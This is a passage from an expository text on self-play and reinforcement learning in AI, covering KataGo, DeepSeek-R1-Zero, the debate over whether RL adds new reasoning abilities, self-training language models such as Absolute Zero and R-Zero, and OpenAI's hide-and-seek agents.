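Budd and Scarfe regard both problems, vulnerability to adversaries and failure to transfer, as signs of shallow pattern-matching. The rings support this view, because KataGo trained on many examples without learning a general idea that people pick up quickly. But a network that can find a new move on a 7 by 7 board has learned more than a list of positions from the standard game. KataGo's flexibility also differs from the kind Silver described. It can switch between rules it has practised, while a person who has just heard about the corner bonus in Tibetan Go can aim for the corners in the first game.

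### Using human games to find the gaps

Human data can help fill some of the gaps that self-play leaves. Le Bottin Linux's *KataGo*, which reproduces the project's own description, says that KataGo does not need outside data to reach top strength. Such data still seems to help a little against some opponents, and it helps noticeably when people use KataGo to analyse their games, because those games contain situations that do not occur in self-play.

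The ring positions came from people too, including online players who found new versions of the problem. AlphaGo learned to imitate the moves in human games, whereas KataGo starts from a ring position and plays both sides itself. People therefore choose where it practises, but the results of the games determine which moves it learns. This avoids teaching it human habits of play, but it still gets little practice in positions that don't arise in its own games and that no person or adversary has found.

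## What reinforcement learning adds to a language model

KataGo gets little practice in positions its own games never reach. Language models that learn from their own answers have the same problem, because an answer the model never writes can't earn a reward. Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about how much this matters. Some think reinforcement learning gives a language model new abilities, while others think it only makes the model more reliable at things it could already do on a lucky attempt.

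Developers usually train language models in two stages. The first produces a base model by training it to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text, most of it written by people. In the second, the model answers questions, and training raises the probability of answers that earn a reward. A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as running a program to see whether it passes its tests.

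### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025). The model saw no worked human solutions in its second stage of training. It received questions in mathematics, coding, science and logic, and was told to write out its reasoning before its answer. A program scored each answer 1 if it matched a reference answer or passed a set of tests, and 0 if not. The model also earned a reward for setting out its reasoning in the required format, but nobody judged the reasoning itself. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to determine whether they are correct.

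The model wrote 16 answers to each question, and training compared them with one another. Each answer with reward r received the weight

A = (r − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

Suppose answers are scored only on correctness, and 4 of the 16 are right. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets a weight of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the correct answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable. If only one answer is right, its weight is 3.87, so a rare success has a larger effect.

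The main test was the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for strong high-school students. The model's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, well above the average for student competitors. Its answers grew to thousands of tokens, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches. DeepSeek's researchers describe an "aha moment" when the model suddenly began to use the word "wait" much more often as it reconsidered its reasoning.

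This was learning without human data only in a narrow sense. The base model had learned from 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, including a lot of mathematics and code. Guo and colleagues write that this exposure lets the model produce plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning can then pick out the good ones. People had also written many of the questions, including those from exams and competitions.

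DeepSeek left worked solutions out of R1-Zero's training because it suspected that human ways of reasoning might restrict what the model tried. This is a small-scale version of the strong claim that human data holds a learner back, and one of DeepSeek's own comparisons offers some support for it. DeepSeek first trained a second model, DeepSeek-R1, on several thousand examples of reasoning in a conversational, human style, and then used reinforcement learning. At that stage the model scored 74.0% on the AIME and 73.9% on a Chinese olympiad, while R1-Zero scored 77.9% and 88.1%. But DeepSeek also rewarded this version of R1 for keeping to one language, which it found slightly reduced performance. The examples were also not purely human, since people and another model had rewritten them from R1-Zero's answers.

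### How it differs from AlphaGo Zero

| | AlphaGo Zero | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random weights | A base model trained on human text |
| Practice | Games against itself | A fixed set of questions with known answers or tests |
| Search during training | 1,600 simulations per move | None; 16 complete answers per question |
| Source of unusual attempts | Random noise added to the move probabilities | Random sampling from the model's own probabilities |
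| Main reward | Win or loss | Correct or incorrect answer |

AlphaGo Zero's network learned to imitate a search that played better than the network alone, while R1-Zero had only its own answers to learn from. DeepSeek tried tree search and gave it up. A Go player has at most 362 options per turn, but a language model chooses among many thousands of tokens, thousands of times per answer. *DeepSearch* (2025) makes the search more manageable by treating 256 tokens as one move, which limits an answer to about 64 moves. Larger blocks would make the search shallower but leave fewer branches to explore.

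R1-Zero also lacked the added noise that sometimes led AlphaGo Zero to try a move to which its network gave a probability of 0.0001, so it tried a token with that probability only about once in 10,000 opportunities. Adding similar noise to text would probably do little good, since most random departures from what a base model would write are nonsense.

An opponent in self-play also improves along with the learner, while a fixed set of questions does not get harder. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that if every answer to a question is wrong, each reward equals the average and all the weights are 0. The question then teaches the model nothing. If the model answers correctly with probability p, the chance that 16 attempts include both right and wrong answers is

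1 − (1 − p)¹⁶ − p¹⁶.

This is almost 100% when p is 0.5, about 15% when p is 0.01, and about 1 in 60 million when p is one in a billion.

### How far a reward can move a probability

The doubt about new abilities has a mathematical form. Training often includes a penalty for moving away from the base model, so that the model keeps writing sensible text. The aim is then to maximise

average reward − b · KL(π, base),

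where π is the new policy and KL measures how far its probabilities have moved from the base model's. The number b sets the strength of the penalty. For an answer y with reward r(y), the best policy is

π*(y) = base(y) · exp(r(y)/b) / Z,

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the aim turns it into b · log Z − b · KL(π, π*). KL is never negative and equals 0 only when the two policies match, so no policy does better than π*. The formula has the same shape as the one for the Diplomacy agent Diplodocus, with the base model in place of human play.

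If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, a probability p of answering correctly becomes

p · exp(1/b) / (p · exp(1/b) + 1 − p).

At b = 0.2, exp(1/b) is about 148, so the probability of a correct answer rises from 0.01 to about 0.60. A probability of 10⁻⁹ rises only to about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷, so the answer would still almost never appear.

The main obstacle is that the model must write a correct answer before training can reinforce it. The penalty matters less. DeepSeek set b to 0.001 and replaced the penalty's reference model with the latest version every 400 steps. Even at b = 0.2, five rounds of reaching the best policy and then resetting the reference would raise a correct answer's probability from 10⁻⁹ to about 0.99. That calculation assumes that training can find the best policy. R1-Zero wrote about 5.3 million answers during training. If a correct answer had a probability of 10⁻⁹ throughout,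 it would probably never have appeared, even if every attempt had been at the same question.

People sometimes argue that reinforcement learning cannot produce anything outside the base model's support, meaning all the texts to which the base model gives a probability above zero. Strictly speaking, this excludes nothing, because a language model gives every possible text some probability, however small. Even choosing tokens at random would eventually produce a correct proof. The argument applies only when the number of attempts is limited, and its conclusion depends on that limit.

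### One attempt or many

Researchers therefore compare models by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is correct. If the attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

In a hypothetical test of ten problems, the base model has a 0.01 chance of solving each one. After training, it has a 0.9 chance of solving each of six problems and no chance of solving the other four.

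| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 54% |
| 16 | 15% | 60% |
| 256 | 92% | 60% |

The base model starts to outperform the trained model at 92 attempts. The trained model is still the better choice for a single answer, but the base model might do better for someone with an automatic checker and plenty of computing power.

A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average will still fail 256 times in a row about 77% of the time. A run of 256 failures is therefore not enough to tell whether training removed an ability or only made a correct answer less likely.

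### The case that training only sharpens

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which started much of the dispute, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The mathematics tests used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The study also tested coding and questions about images, where the starting models had usually received some further training before reinforcement learning.

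The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and usually passed them as attempts increased. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. On the 30 AIME problems from 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved.

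Further training widened the gap. Over 450 steps in one run with the 7-billion-parameter model, the single-attempt score on unseen competition problems rose from 10.2% to 28.3%, while pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%. This run had no penalty for diverging from the base model, so such a penalty can't explain the drop in pass@256. Adding a small penalty made pass@128 much worse.

Lucky guesses could have helped the base models, since an AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems that a model had solved. The base model had produced at least one valid argument for 24 of the 25 problems they checked from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The coding results followed the same pattern, and a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

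They concluded that all the reasoning in the trained models was already present in the base models, but their evidence doesn't fully support this. In the coding results they list for one range of problems, the trained model solved 20, including one that its starting model never solved. They also found that the base model assigned the trained model's answers probabilities similar to those of answers it was likely to write itself, but they tested only two problems.

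It is also unclear when a piece of reasoning counts as "present" in the base model. Any particular answer several thousand tokens long is extremely unlikely, even from the model that wrote it. The relevant test is whether the base model can produce the same kind of solution, and deciding whether two answers use the same method takes judgement.

Yue and colleagues found that distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's answers, did raise the whole pass@k curve in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning. In this comparison, imitation widened the range of problems a model could solve, while learning from its own attempts did not. This is in tension with Silver and Sutton's argument that experience is the way past the limits of imitation, although DeepSeek-R1 had itself learned partly by reinforcement.

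### Longer training and more attempts

Yue's longest comparison of this kind lasted 450 steps, whereas R1-Zero trained for 10,400. Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) report in *ProRL* that prolonged training uncovered reasoning strategies that base models could not reach even with extensive sampling. If so, the narrowing that Yue and colleagues saw may be specific to short training runs.

NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL* reports that after thousands of steps the gains shrank and performance sometimes began to fall. The company then sampled more answers to each question, which makes rare successes more likely to appear. A correct answer with a probability of 0.001 has less than a 2% chance of appearing in 16 attempts, but about a 40% chance in 512. Yue and colleagues had seen pass@k improve slightly when they went from 8 answers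 per question to 32, though the base model still finished ahead.

### Combining steps that already work

Reinforcement learning can also make a model likely to produce an answer it never sampled during training. The same network handles every question, so training on easy problems can affect its answers to hard ones. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model has a 0.126 probability of getting each one right. Its chance of solving the whole problem is about 10⁻⁹. If practice on other problems raises the probability for each step to 0.9, that chance becomes about 35%.

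In February 2026, Wang, Li and colleagues tested this in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* using artificial algebra that the models were unlikely to have been trained on. One of their four systems uses letters for the positions of three rotors and adds them, going back to A after Z. Adding B, B, C to A, C, Z gives B, D, B. The researchers trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models on single additions or similar one-step tasks, then tested them on tasks with two to five steps.

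Of the longer tasks that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before training, the trained model solved 22.6% at least one time in eight, and its average success rate on those was about 60%. The models' accuracy on individual steps also predicted their accuracy on whole tasks fairly well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. So practising the parts can make a model good at combinations it has never practised.

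Whether this is a new ability depends on the number of attempts. Wang and colleagues give the example of a task with five steps. A model with a 0.3 chance of completing each step has a 0.3⁵, or about 0.0024, chance of completing the whole task. Raising the chance per step to 0.7 increases this to about 0.168. They treat the weaker model as incapable of the task, but it would have about a 27% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts, and about a 92% chance in 1,024. With the larger numbers of attempts that Yue and colleagues sometimes used, some of the "impossible" tasks might have counted as solvable from the start.

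The difference between 0.0024 and 0.168 matters to a user who needs an answer today. In Boden's terms, though, the model is combining familiar operations under fixed rules, which is well short of transformation. Training also made the Llama and Gemma models noticeably worse at some single steps they had previously done well.

### Help from a teacher

In June 2026, Cai and colleagues published a curriculum for questions on which every attempt fails. They first gave a model 256 attempts at each training problem to find those at the edge of its ability. Another model then supplied between 20 and 43 worked solutions to such problems. The first model learned from these solutions, then practised by reinforcement learning on problems in a suitable range of difficulty. The researchers repeated this cycle three times with each of five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters.

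Curriculum training raised average pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models on two years of AIME problems and a standard set of 500 mathematics problems. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. There were 538 cases in which one of the five starting models failed to solve a problem, and the curriculum models solved 226 of these.

This shows that a model can learn to solve more problems through training that includes reinforcement learning, but the new ideas may have come from the teacher. The teacher supplied only about sixty to a hundred solutions, but they were chosen for exactly the problems where the model had nothing of its own to learn from. Cai and colleagues don't report results for the same curriculum without the teacher, which would show how much the solutions contributed.

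Their results for ordinary reinforcement learning varied more than the average suggests. It raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 12.2% to 36.7% without a teacher, slightly more than the curriculum did, but cut Llama 3.1's pass@256 on the 500 problems from 73.6% to 55.4%. The loss that Yue and colleagues observed is therefore common but not inevitable.

### A few decisions per hundred

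In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (October 2026) looked for the places where a trained model's choices make the difference. They used Qwen3-4B-Base, a base model with 4 billion parameters, and 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Reinforcement learning had raised the model's score from 10.0% to 19.3%.

The researchers ran the base model and the trained model together. The base model wrote the text, except where the two models ranked different next tokens highest. In those places, the researchers inserted the trained model's token. These insertions made up about 4% of the text but raised the score to 18.4%, achieving roughly 90% of the gain from training.

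The "few decisions" in the paper's title amount to about 250 insertions in an average answer of 6,200 tokens, and each one affects everything that follows. The first had an unusually large effect. The trained model began its answers with "Alright", and making only this change to the base model produced 35% of the gain.

DeepSeek noticed an increase in the word "wait", which seems to be more a symptom than a cause. Zhang's trained model used it about 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 for the base model. But when the researchers forced the base model to write "Wait" at set points, its score dropped to 4.5%. Pausing to check helps only in the right places. In a sample of successful answers, about three-quarters of the insertions were ordinary changes of wording.

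Zhang and colleagues also tried to get the improvement by making the base model's likely answers even likelier, but this produced no consistent gain on the AIME. The reward therefore seems to have given the model information about which options were worth choosing, as well as any boost it gave to answers that were already likely.

| Qwen3-4B on 120 AIME problems | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
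| Base model | 10.3% | 61.6% |
| Trained model | 19.8% | 61.4% |
| Base model with insertions | 19.0% | 67.5% |

These figures come from a separate, larger run. The trained model again lost its lead at 256 attempts, as Yue and colleagues would expect, but the combination did better than the trained model. Apparently, it is possible to keep useful choices learned from reward while avoiding some of the loss of variety that comes with them. The combination's lead over the base model could still be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues also say that their result does not establish that training creates reasoning the base model could not produce.

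### What remains open

By late 2026, there is little doubt that reinforcement learning can make a language model far more reliable, and that ordinary training often makes its answers less varied in the process. A model can also clearly learn to complete long tasks that it would otherwise almost never finish, by getting better at the steps. Training can extend what a model solves in a few hundred attempts, despite earlier claims that it never could. It is still undecided whether training can produce a kind of reasoning that the base model lacks.

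Pass@256 alone isn't enough to answer that question, partly because scores depend so much on how researchers run the test. Cai and colleagues recorded 23.3% and 12.2% for Qwen3-8B on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, while Zhang and colleagues recorded 68.3% for Qwen3-8B-Base over four years of the same competition. The model versions and problems differed, but a gap this large probably also reflects settings such as the prompt or the answer length limit. Yue, Wang, Cai and Zhang also worked with models of at most 32 billion parameters, whereas R1-Zero has 671 billion. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows what a much stronger model can help achieve, but we can't tell from it which stage of the model's training supplied the ideas.

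A better test would look at methods as well as answers. *OMEGA* (2025), a set of mathematics problems based on Boden's three kinds of creativity, separates three ways a test can differ from training. Exploratory problems extend a method the model has practised. Compositional problems require it to combine methods, such as finding a greatest common divisor and finding the roots of a polynomial. Transformative problems require a different way of thinking, such as working backwards instead of listing cases. For example, to count the five-letter strings of c, a and t that contain at least one t, a model could add up the cases with one t, two t's and so on, but it is quicker to subtract the 32 strings with no t from the total of 243.

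Even in the transformative problems, the question and the correct answer are fixed, so these problems involve changing the method, not mathematics itself. The text used in a model's first stage of training may also have described the "new" method. Success would then show that the model had learned when to use a method people had already written down.

The most informative experiment would therefore control the base model's training data. Researchers could remove every text that uses a particular technique, train a base model on the rest, and then apply reinforcement learning to problems that need the technique, with no teacher and with proofs that a computer can check. They would give the base model as many attempts as the reinforcement learning had used. If both models found the technique, reinforcement learning would have made it easier to reach. If only the trained model found it, training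 would have added something that sampling from the base model could not supply in the same number of attempts. This is a smaller version of Hassabis's proposal to train a system on nothing later than 1910, but it would not need a historic discovery, because the technique has to be new only to the model.

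## Language models that train without human tasks or text

DeepSeek-R1-Zero still needed a fixed set of questions and a base model trained on human text. Researchers have since tried to do without both. *LongZero* (2026) traces this work back to AlphaGo Zero. Most of these systems write their own questions but start from a base model trained on human text. One system, from September 2026, also does without human text.

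### Absolute Zero: a model that sets its own problems

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a single language model both to propose coding tasks and to solve them. Each task involves a program, an input and an output. For example, a program might double a number and add one, so that an input of 3 gives an output of 7. The model practises three types of task:

- **Deduction:** given the program and the input 3, predict the output.
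- **Abduction:** given the program and the output 7, find an input that produces it.
- **Induction:** given some pairs of inputs and outputs and a short description, write the program. Further pairs, which the model has not seen, test the result.

For the first two types, the model proposes a Python program and an input, and the system runs the program to get the output. The model can therefore set problems it can't yet solve, because running a program is often much easier than working backwards from its result. The system also uses Python to check the answers. It rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different results when run twice.

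The same model attempts each proposed task several times. If its success rate is p, the proposer's reward is

1 − p, or 0 if p is 0 or 1.

A task gets a reward of 0.9 if the model solves it in 1 of 10 attempts, 0.5 if it solves it in 5, and 0.1 if it solves it in 9. Tasks that the model always or never solves get no reward. The formula therefore gives the highest rewards to tasks that the model rarely solves, although Zhao and colleagues describe it as favouring moderate difficulty.

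Training began with one trivial program, which returns its input unchanged. The researchers' best 7-billion-parameter model started from a version of Qwen2.5 specialised in code. Its average score rose from 56.6% to 61.6% on coding tests and from 23.9% to 39.1% on mathematics tests, although this training used only coding tasks. The mean of the two averages was 50.4%, higher than the 48.6% reached by the best comparison model trained on human questions.

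That rival, however, had started from the general version of Qwen2.5, from which Absolute Zero reached only 46.8%. With Llama 3.1, Absolute Zero added 3.2 points, less than the 4.5 added by training on human questions. Absolute Zero clearly beat the other models that started from the coding version, the best of which reached 44.3%. These mixed results show that a model can improve a good deal without human questions, but they give little support to the strong claim that human data holds a learner back.

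Training the model to propose tasks also made little difference. When the researchers trained only the solver and prompted the model to propose tasks, the score fell from 46.8% to 45.4%. Most of the benefit seems to have come from practising on tasks that Python could check.

The base model had also been trained on a lot of human text and code, which influenced the tasks it generated. One of its programs calculated the area of a triangle with Heron's formula, which it almost certainly did not derive independently.

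### When a model marks its own answers

Python can check answers to only some kinds of question. *Query-Conditioned Test-Time Self-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that language tasks often lack the well-defined environment and reliable checks of a board game. Several later systems therefore get feedback from the model itself.

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, made two copies of a base model, a Challenger and a Solver, and trained them in turn. The Challenger writes mathematics questions, and the Solver answers each one ten times. The most common answer counts as correct. If a share p of the answers agree with it, the Challenger earns

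1 − 2|p − ½|,

minus a penalty if the question resembles others in the same batch. This reward is 1 when half the answers agree but only 0.2 when nine out of ten do. Rewards for the Solver's answers vary most when p is ½, which gives its training the most to work with.

The Challenger then writes 8,000 questions. The researchers keep those for which three to seven of the Solver's ten answers agree, and train the Solver to give the majority answer. Three rounds raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on seven mathematics tests by about 7 points, from roughly 43%. The 8-billion-parameter version gained about 5 points.

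The most common answer may be wrong. Suppose the right answer is 12, but the Solver answers 15 in five attempts, 12 in three, and something else in the other two. The Challenger earns the maximum reward, the question passes the filter, and training makes the Solver more likely to answer 15. As with the language models that imitated weak chess players, voting can remove mistakes that vary between attempts, but it reinforces a mistake that many attempts share.

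*Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) modifies R-Zero by using several versions of the Solver and giving the Challenger extra reward for questions they answer differently. This should steer practice towards questions where at least one version gives a different answer from the usual one. But the label is still a majority vote, so it can't correct a mistake that most of the versions make.

Voting also requires answers that match exactly, so it does not work for an essay or a piece of advice. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *G-Zero*, use hints instead. A Proposer writes a question and a hint, and a Generator answers the question without seeing the hint. The Proposer's reward depends on how much less likely the hint would have made that answer:

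δ = average over the answer's tokens of [log P(token without hint) − log P(token with hint)].

δ is 0 if the hint changes nothing, and log 2, or about 0.69, if the hint halves the probability of every token. The Generator then learns to prefer the answer it gives with the hint to the one it gave without it, so that it eventually gives the better answer without the hint.

But a misleading hint can change an answer as much as a helpful one. The researchers prove that an idealised version of the method improves the Generator, but the proof assumes that hinted answers are usually better. They also had to penalise long hints, because a Proposer could otherwise increase δ just by writing more. The hints do seem to help in practice, since G-Zero gained 3.74 points on AlpacaEval, a test of open-ended answers, and 5.21 on the 2025 AIME.

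Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *J-Zero*, add a third model, a Judge, which scores the Solver's answers. A fixed Judge can teach only the distinctions it already makes, so they train it alongside the other two. If the Judge learned from its own scores, it might reinforce its own biases. It learns instead from pairs of answers in which one should be better because of how the system produced it:

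- The Solver's answer should beat the Challenger's, because only the Solver has practised answering.
- An answer put together from solutions to smaller parts of a task should beat one that the Solver wrote in a single attempt.

J-Zero averaged 4.2 points higher than earlier methods on tasks with checkable answers and 8.0 points higher on tasks without them. It also kept improving for at least ten rounds, while the earlier methods got worse after two. However, its Judge started as Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing model for scoring answers. The "zero data" in the paper's title therefore doesn't count the data used to train that model or the text the Solver and Challenger had already learned from.

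### Why self-training stalls

R-Zero's gains did not last. Its smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after one round. The 4-billion-parameter model improved for three rounds and then declined sharply. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) attribute this to concept drift, in which a model reinforces its own biases until it moves away from the facts, and diversity collapse, in which its questions become more and more alike.

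To remedy this, they added a little human data to R-Zero's method. They took 1% or 5% of a collection of 232,000 questions from the web, showed some to the Challenger as examples, and mixed them into the Solver's practice. The table compares average scores on nine tests of mathematics and general reasoning.

| Training after the base model | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.9 | 49.9 |
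| Absolute Zero | 46.9 | 52.8 |
| R-Zero | 48.2 | 53.7 |
| R-Zero's method with 5% of the human questions | 50.7 | 56.7 |
| All the human questions | 54.3 | 56.0 |

Human questions helped both models. The larger one, trained on 5% of them plus its own questions, did slightly better than a model trained on the whole collection. Perhaps stronger learners need fewer human questions, as Silver and Sutton would expect, but two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

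In *Explorer-Zero*, Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026) trained agents to use simulated apps that people had built. A proposer explores the apps and completes each task itself before setting it, so the system can check whether the solver reaches the same result. Human-written tasks also had a small advantage here. Agents trained on them succeeded 62.65% of the time, compared with 59.67% for agents trained on the proposer's tasks. Training on the proposer's tasks first and then on human ones worked better than using human tasks alone.

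Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, offer a more general explanation. They argue that self-play keeps improving a model only if each round supplies more learnable information, meaning patterns that the model can pick up and reuse. A string of identical digits contains almost none, and neither does a string of random digits, however hard it is to predict. The researchers estimate the amount in a set of tokens as

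Σ [log 1/P_before(token) − log 1/P_after(token)],

where P_before is the probability the model gave each token just before training on it, and P_after is the probability it gives once training is complete. With logarithms to base 2, a token whose probability rises from 0.25 to 0.5 adds one bit. A random digit that stays at 0.1 adds nothing.

When the researchers ran self-play in the style of Absolute Zero, this measure fluctuated instead of rising steadily. The solver got worse, and the proposer's tasks became limited to a few patterns. Liu and colleagues also note that Absolute Zero's proposer tended to produce trivial tasks such as f(x) = x.

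They recommend that designers keep tasks harder to solve than to set, give the model more capacity as its data becomes richer, and have it seek information from outside. Their experiments were small, and they concede that the measure is new and that a learnable pattern isn't necessarily useful. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) similarly concludes that once the learnable information runs out, further training is little more than a model imitating itself.

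Both papers point out that a closed loop, which takes in nothing from outside, cannot create new information. But this can't be the whole reason that self-training stalls, because AlphaGo Zero's loop was closed too. It used computation to work out what followed from the rules, with an accurate result for every game and an opponent that improved as it did. A system that rewards popular answers lacks accurate results, and one that sets itself trivial tasks lacks a challenge that grows with its ability. J-Zero's ten rounds of improvement suggest that better feedback can at least postpone a stall.

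### Starting from random weights

In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) trained two networks from random weights. One, the generator, writes short programs for a universal machine, a simple computer that can in principle carry out any computation. The other, the learner, predicts each program's output one byte (a number from 0 to 255) at a time.

The programming language has eight basic instructions, such as adding one to a number, repeating a step or printing a result. The researchers designed it so that any string of instructions runs. Even an untrained generator can therefore write programs that run, which it could hardly do in Lean.

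The learner's objective is the same as in ordinary pretraining, to give the correct next byte as high a probability as possible. The generator's objective is harder to define. If it were rewarded for difficulty, it could simply print random bytes, which are hard to predict but teach the learner nothing. Its reward is instead

r = |g · P(θ_past − θ_now)|.

θ_now is the learner's current weights, and θ_past is its weights at the halfway point of its training so far. The gradient g shows how the prediction error on this output would change with each weight, and P rescales the weights according to the training method. The reward is high if learning from the output would move the weights along the same line as their recent change.

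Take a learner with just two weights, and ignore P. Suppose θ_past − θ_now is (3, 0).

| Program's output | Gradient g | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| A pattern the learner has mastered | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Random bytes | (0, 5) | 0 |
| A pattern that extends what it has been learning | (2, 1) | 6 |

Within 512 rounds, the generator found programs that print the Fibonacci numbers and several other well-known kinds of sequence (all modulo 256, since a byte can't hold a number above 255). When the researchers drew 164 million programs at random, they found only the simplest of these kinds, in which each number differs from the one before by a fixed amount.

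They then tested the learner on web text, images, music, speech, DNA and code, none of which it had seen in training. Its prediction error L fell predictably as the computing power C spent on self-play increased:

L(C) = E + A · C^(−b),

where E is the level that the error approaches but never passes. For web text, b was 0.123, so ten times as much computing removes about 25% of the remaining gap above E. Published values for models trained directly on text range from 0.048 to 0.099. This does not make self-play the better way to learn text, because b measures how quickly the error approaches E, not how low E is.

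Cowsik and colleagues expect E to be higher for self-play. They distinguish universal structure, such as copying and repetition, from contingent information, which depends on the particular world that produced the data. A learner can use a program to learn to recognise a repeated phrase, but it cannot work out which city is the capital of France, however much computing it does.

The learner is still far from an ordinary language model. With a million parameters, it needed 5.34 bits to encode each byte of web text, compared with 8 bits for guessing evenly among all 256 bytes and about 6.6 for guessing evenly among the 95 printable characters of English. Even the largest models in the study had fewer than 25 million parameters. Human design still had an advantage with language. A model trained on randomly generated grammars, which people had designed to have nested structure like sentences,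 did better than self-play on text and code but worse on images, music and speech.

Self-play did give ordinary training a head start. A network that began with self-play weights finished learning from a set of audio recordings after 320 million tokens, compared with 496 million for one that began with random weights. By then the two networks were much closer in accuracy, and the comparison leaves out the computing used for self-play. Cowsik and colleagues do not present their method as a replacement for natural data.

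The universal machine is an extreme case of Dartnall's point about *Hamlet* and English grammar. In principle, the machine has a program that prints each text, picture or piece of music a computer can store, so "only exploring" this space does not limit what self-play could create. The practical limit is the search, since learners trained on randomly chosen programs from the same space improved far more slowly.

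### How close are these systems to AlphaGo Zero?

| System | Starting weights | Source of feedback | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | Trained on human text | Python | The checker, the programming language, three task types, one starting program |
| R-Zero | Trained on human text | A vote among the model's answers | The subject (mathematics), the voting rule, the filter for questions |
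| G-Zero | Trained on human text | The effect of a hint | The hint method, the limits on length and repetition |
| J-Zero | Trained on human text | A Judge that learns | The Judge's starting model, the rules for ranking answers |
| Self-Play Pretraining | Random | The output of programs | The machine, its language, ten shortcut instructions |

People also designed the networks and the reward formulas in every case.

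Absolute Zero starts from human data, as the original AlphaGo did, but it has a reliable check that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, like AlphaGo Zero's. R-Zero and G-Zero have neither AlphaGo Zero's random start nor an independent check, so the "Zero" in their names means only that people supplied no questions or answers for the later stage of training. J-Zero depends on one more previously trained model than R-Zero and G-Zero do.

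Self-Play Pretraining is the only one of the five that starts from scratch, as AlphaGo Zero did. But AlphaGo Zero practised the same game it later played, while this model practises on programs and is then applied to human text. AlphaGo Zero also beat its human-trained predecessors, which Self-Play Pretraining has not come close to doing. Self-Play Pretraining is also not completely free of human data, because the researchers used web text and DNA to choose settings such as the learning rate.

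The reward was also a human choice, and the results depended heavily on it. Cowsik and colleagues tried several formulas on small models before settling on theirs. One similar-sounding alternative rewarded the generator for how much the learner's error on an output actually fell. It raised the error on web text from 5.34 to 7.40 bits per byte, partly because some training runs failed. Programs chosen at random, without a generator, gave 7.75.

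## Learners that generate their own environments

The generator in Self-Play Pretraining writes programs for a second network to predict. Other systems generate whole environments, simulated worlds in which an agent acts and sees what happens. The task space is the set of tasks or environments that such a system could produce. If a learner can alter that set, training without human data might change a domain. Otherwise, the learner only draws more samples from a set that people defined.

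### Hide-and-seek

In 2019, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with walls, boxes and ramps. The agents could drag the boxes and ramps and lock them in place. At each moment, the hiders earned 1 point if the seekers could see none of them and lost 1 otherwise. The seekers received the opposite reward. Neither team earned points for using the objects.

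Each team's progress gave the other a new problem. The seekers learned to chase, so the hiders learned to barricade themselves in with boxes. The seekers then learned to climb over the barricades using ramps, so the hiders learned to take the ramps away first. After many millions of games, the seekers learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the hiders' shelter. The simulator let an agent push itself along even when its feet were off the ground, so an agent holding the box beneath it could move both. The hiders then learned to lock every box before the seekers could start moving.

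OpenAI's researchers hadn't known that their world allowed this "box surfing", so a learner can surprise the people who wrote the rules as well as those who play by them. But the agents had only discovered this possibility, which the physics had allowed since the first game. The trick also depended on a flaw in the simulation and would be useless outside it, because a person standing on a crate can't drag it across a room.

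Some of what the agents learned was more general. The researchers gave them five tasks that people had designed, such as locking boxes in a particular order. On three of the five, agents that had played hide-and-seek learned faster than agents that started from scratch.

Hide-and-seek agents produce new problems for each other, but people choose the world. Systems that also generate the world might go further, and three tests help to show how far:

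1. **Is the encoding of tasks fixed?** An encoding is a format for describing tasks, such as a list of measurements or a programming language. It determines which tasks the system can describe at all.
2. **Is the standard for keeping a task fixed?** A generator produces many useless tasks, so something has to select the good ones.
3. **Can what the system learns alter either of them?**

### POET: courses of the right difficulty

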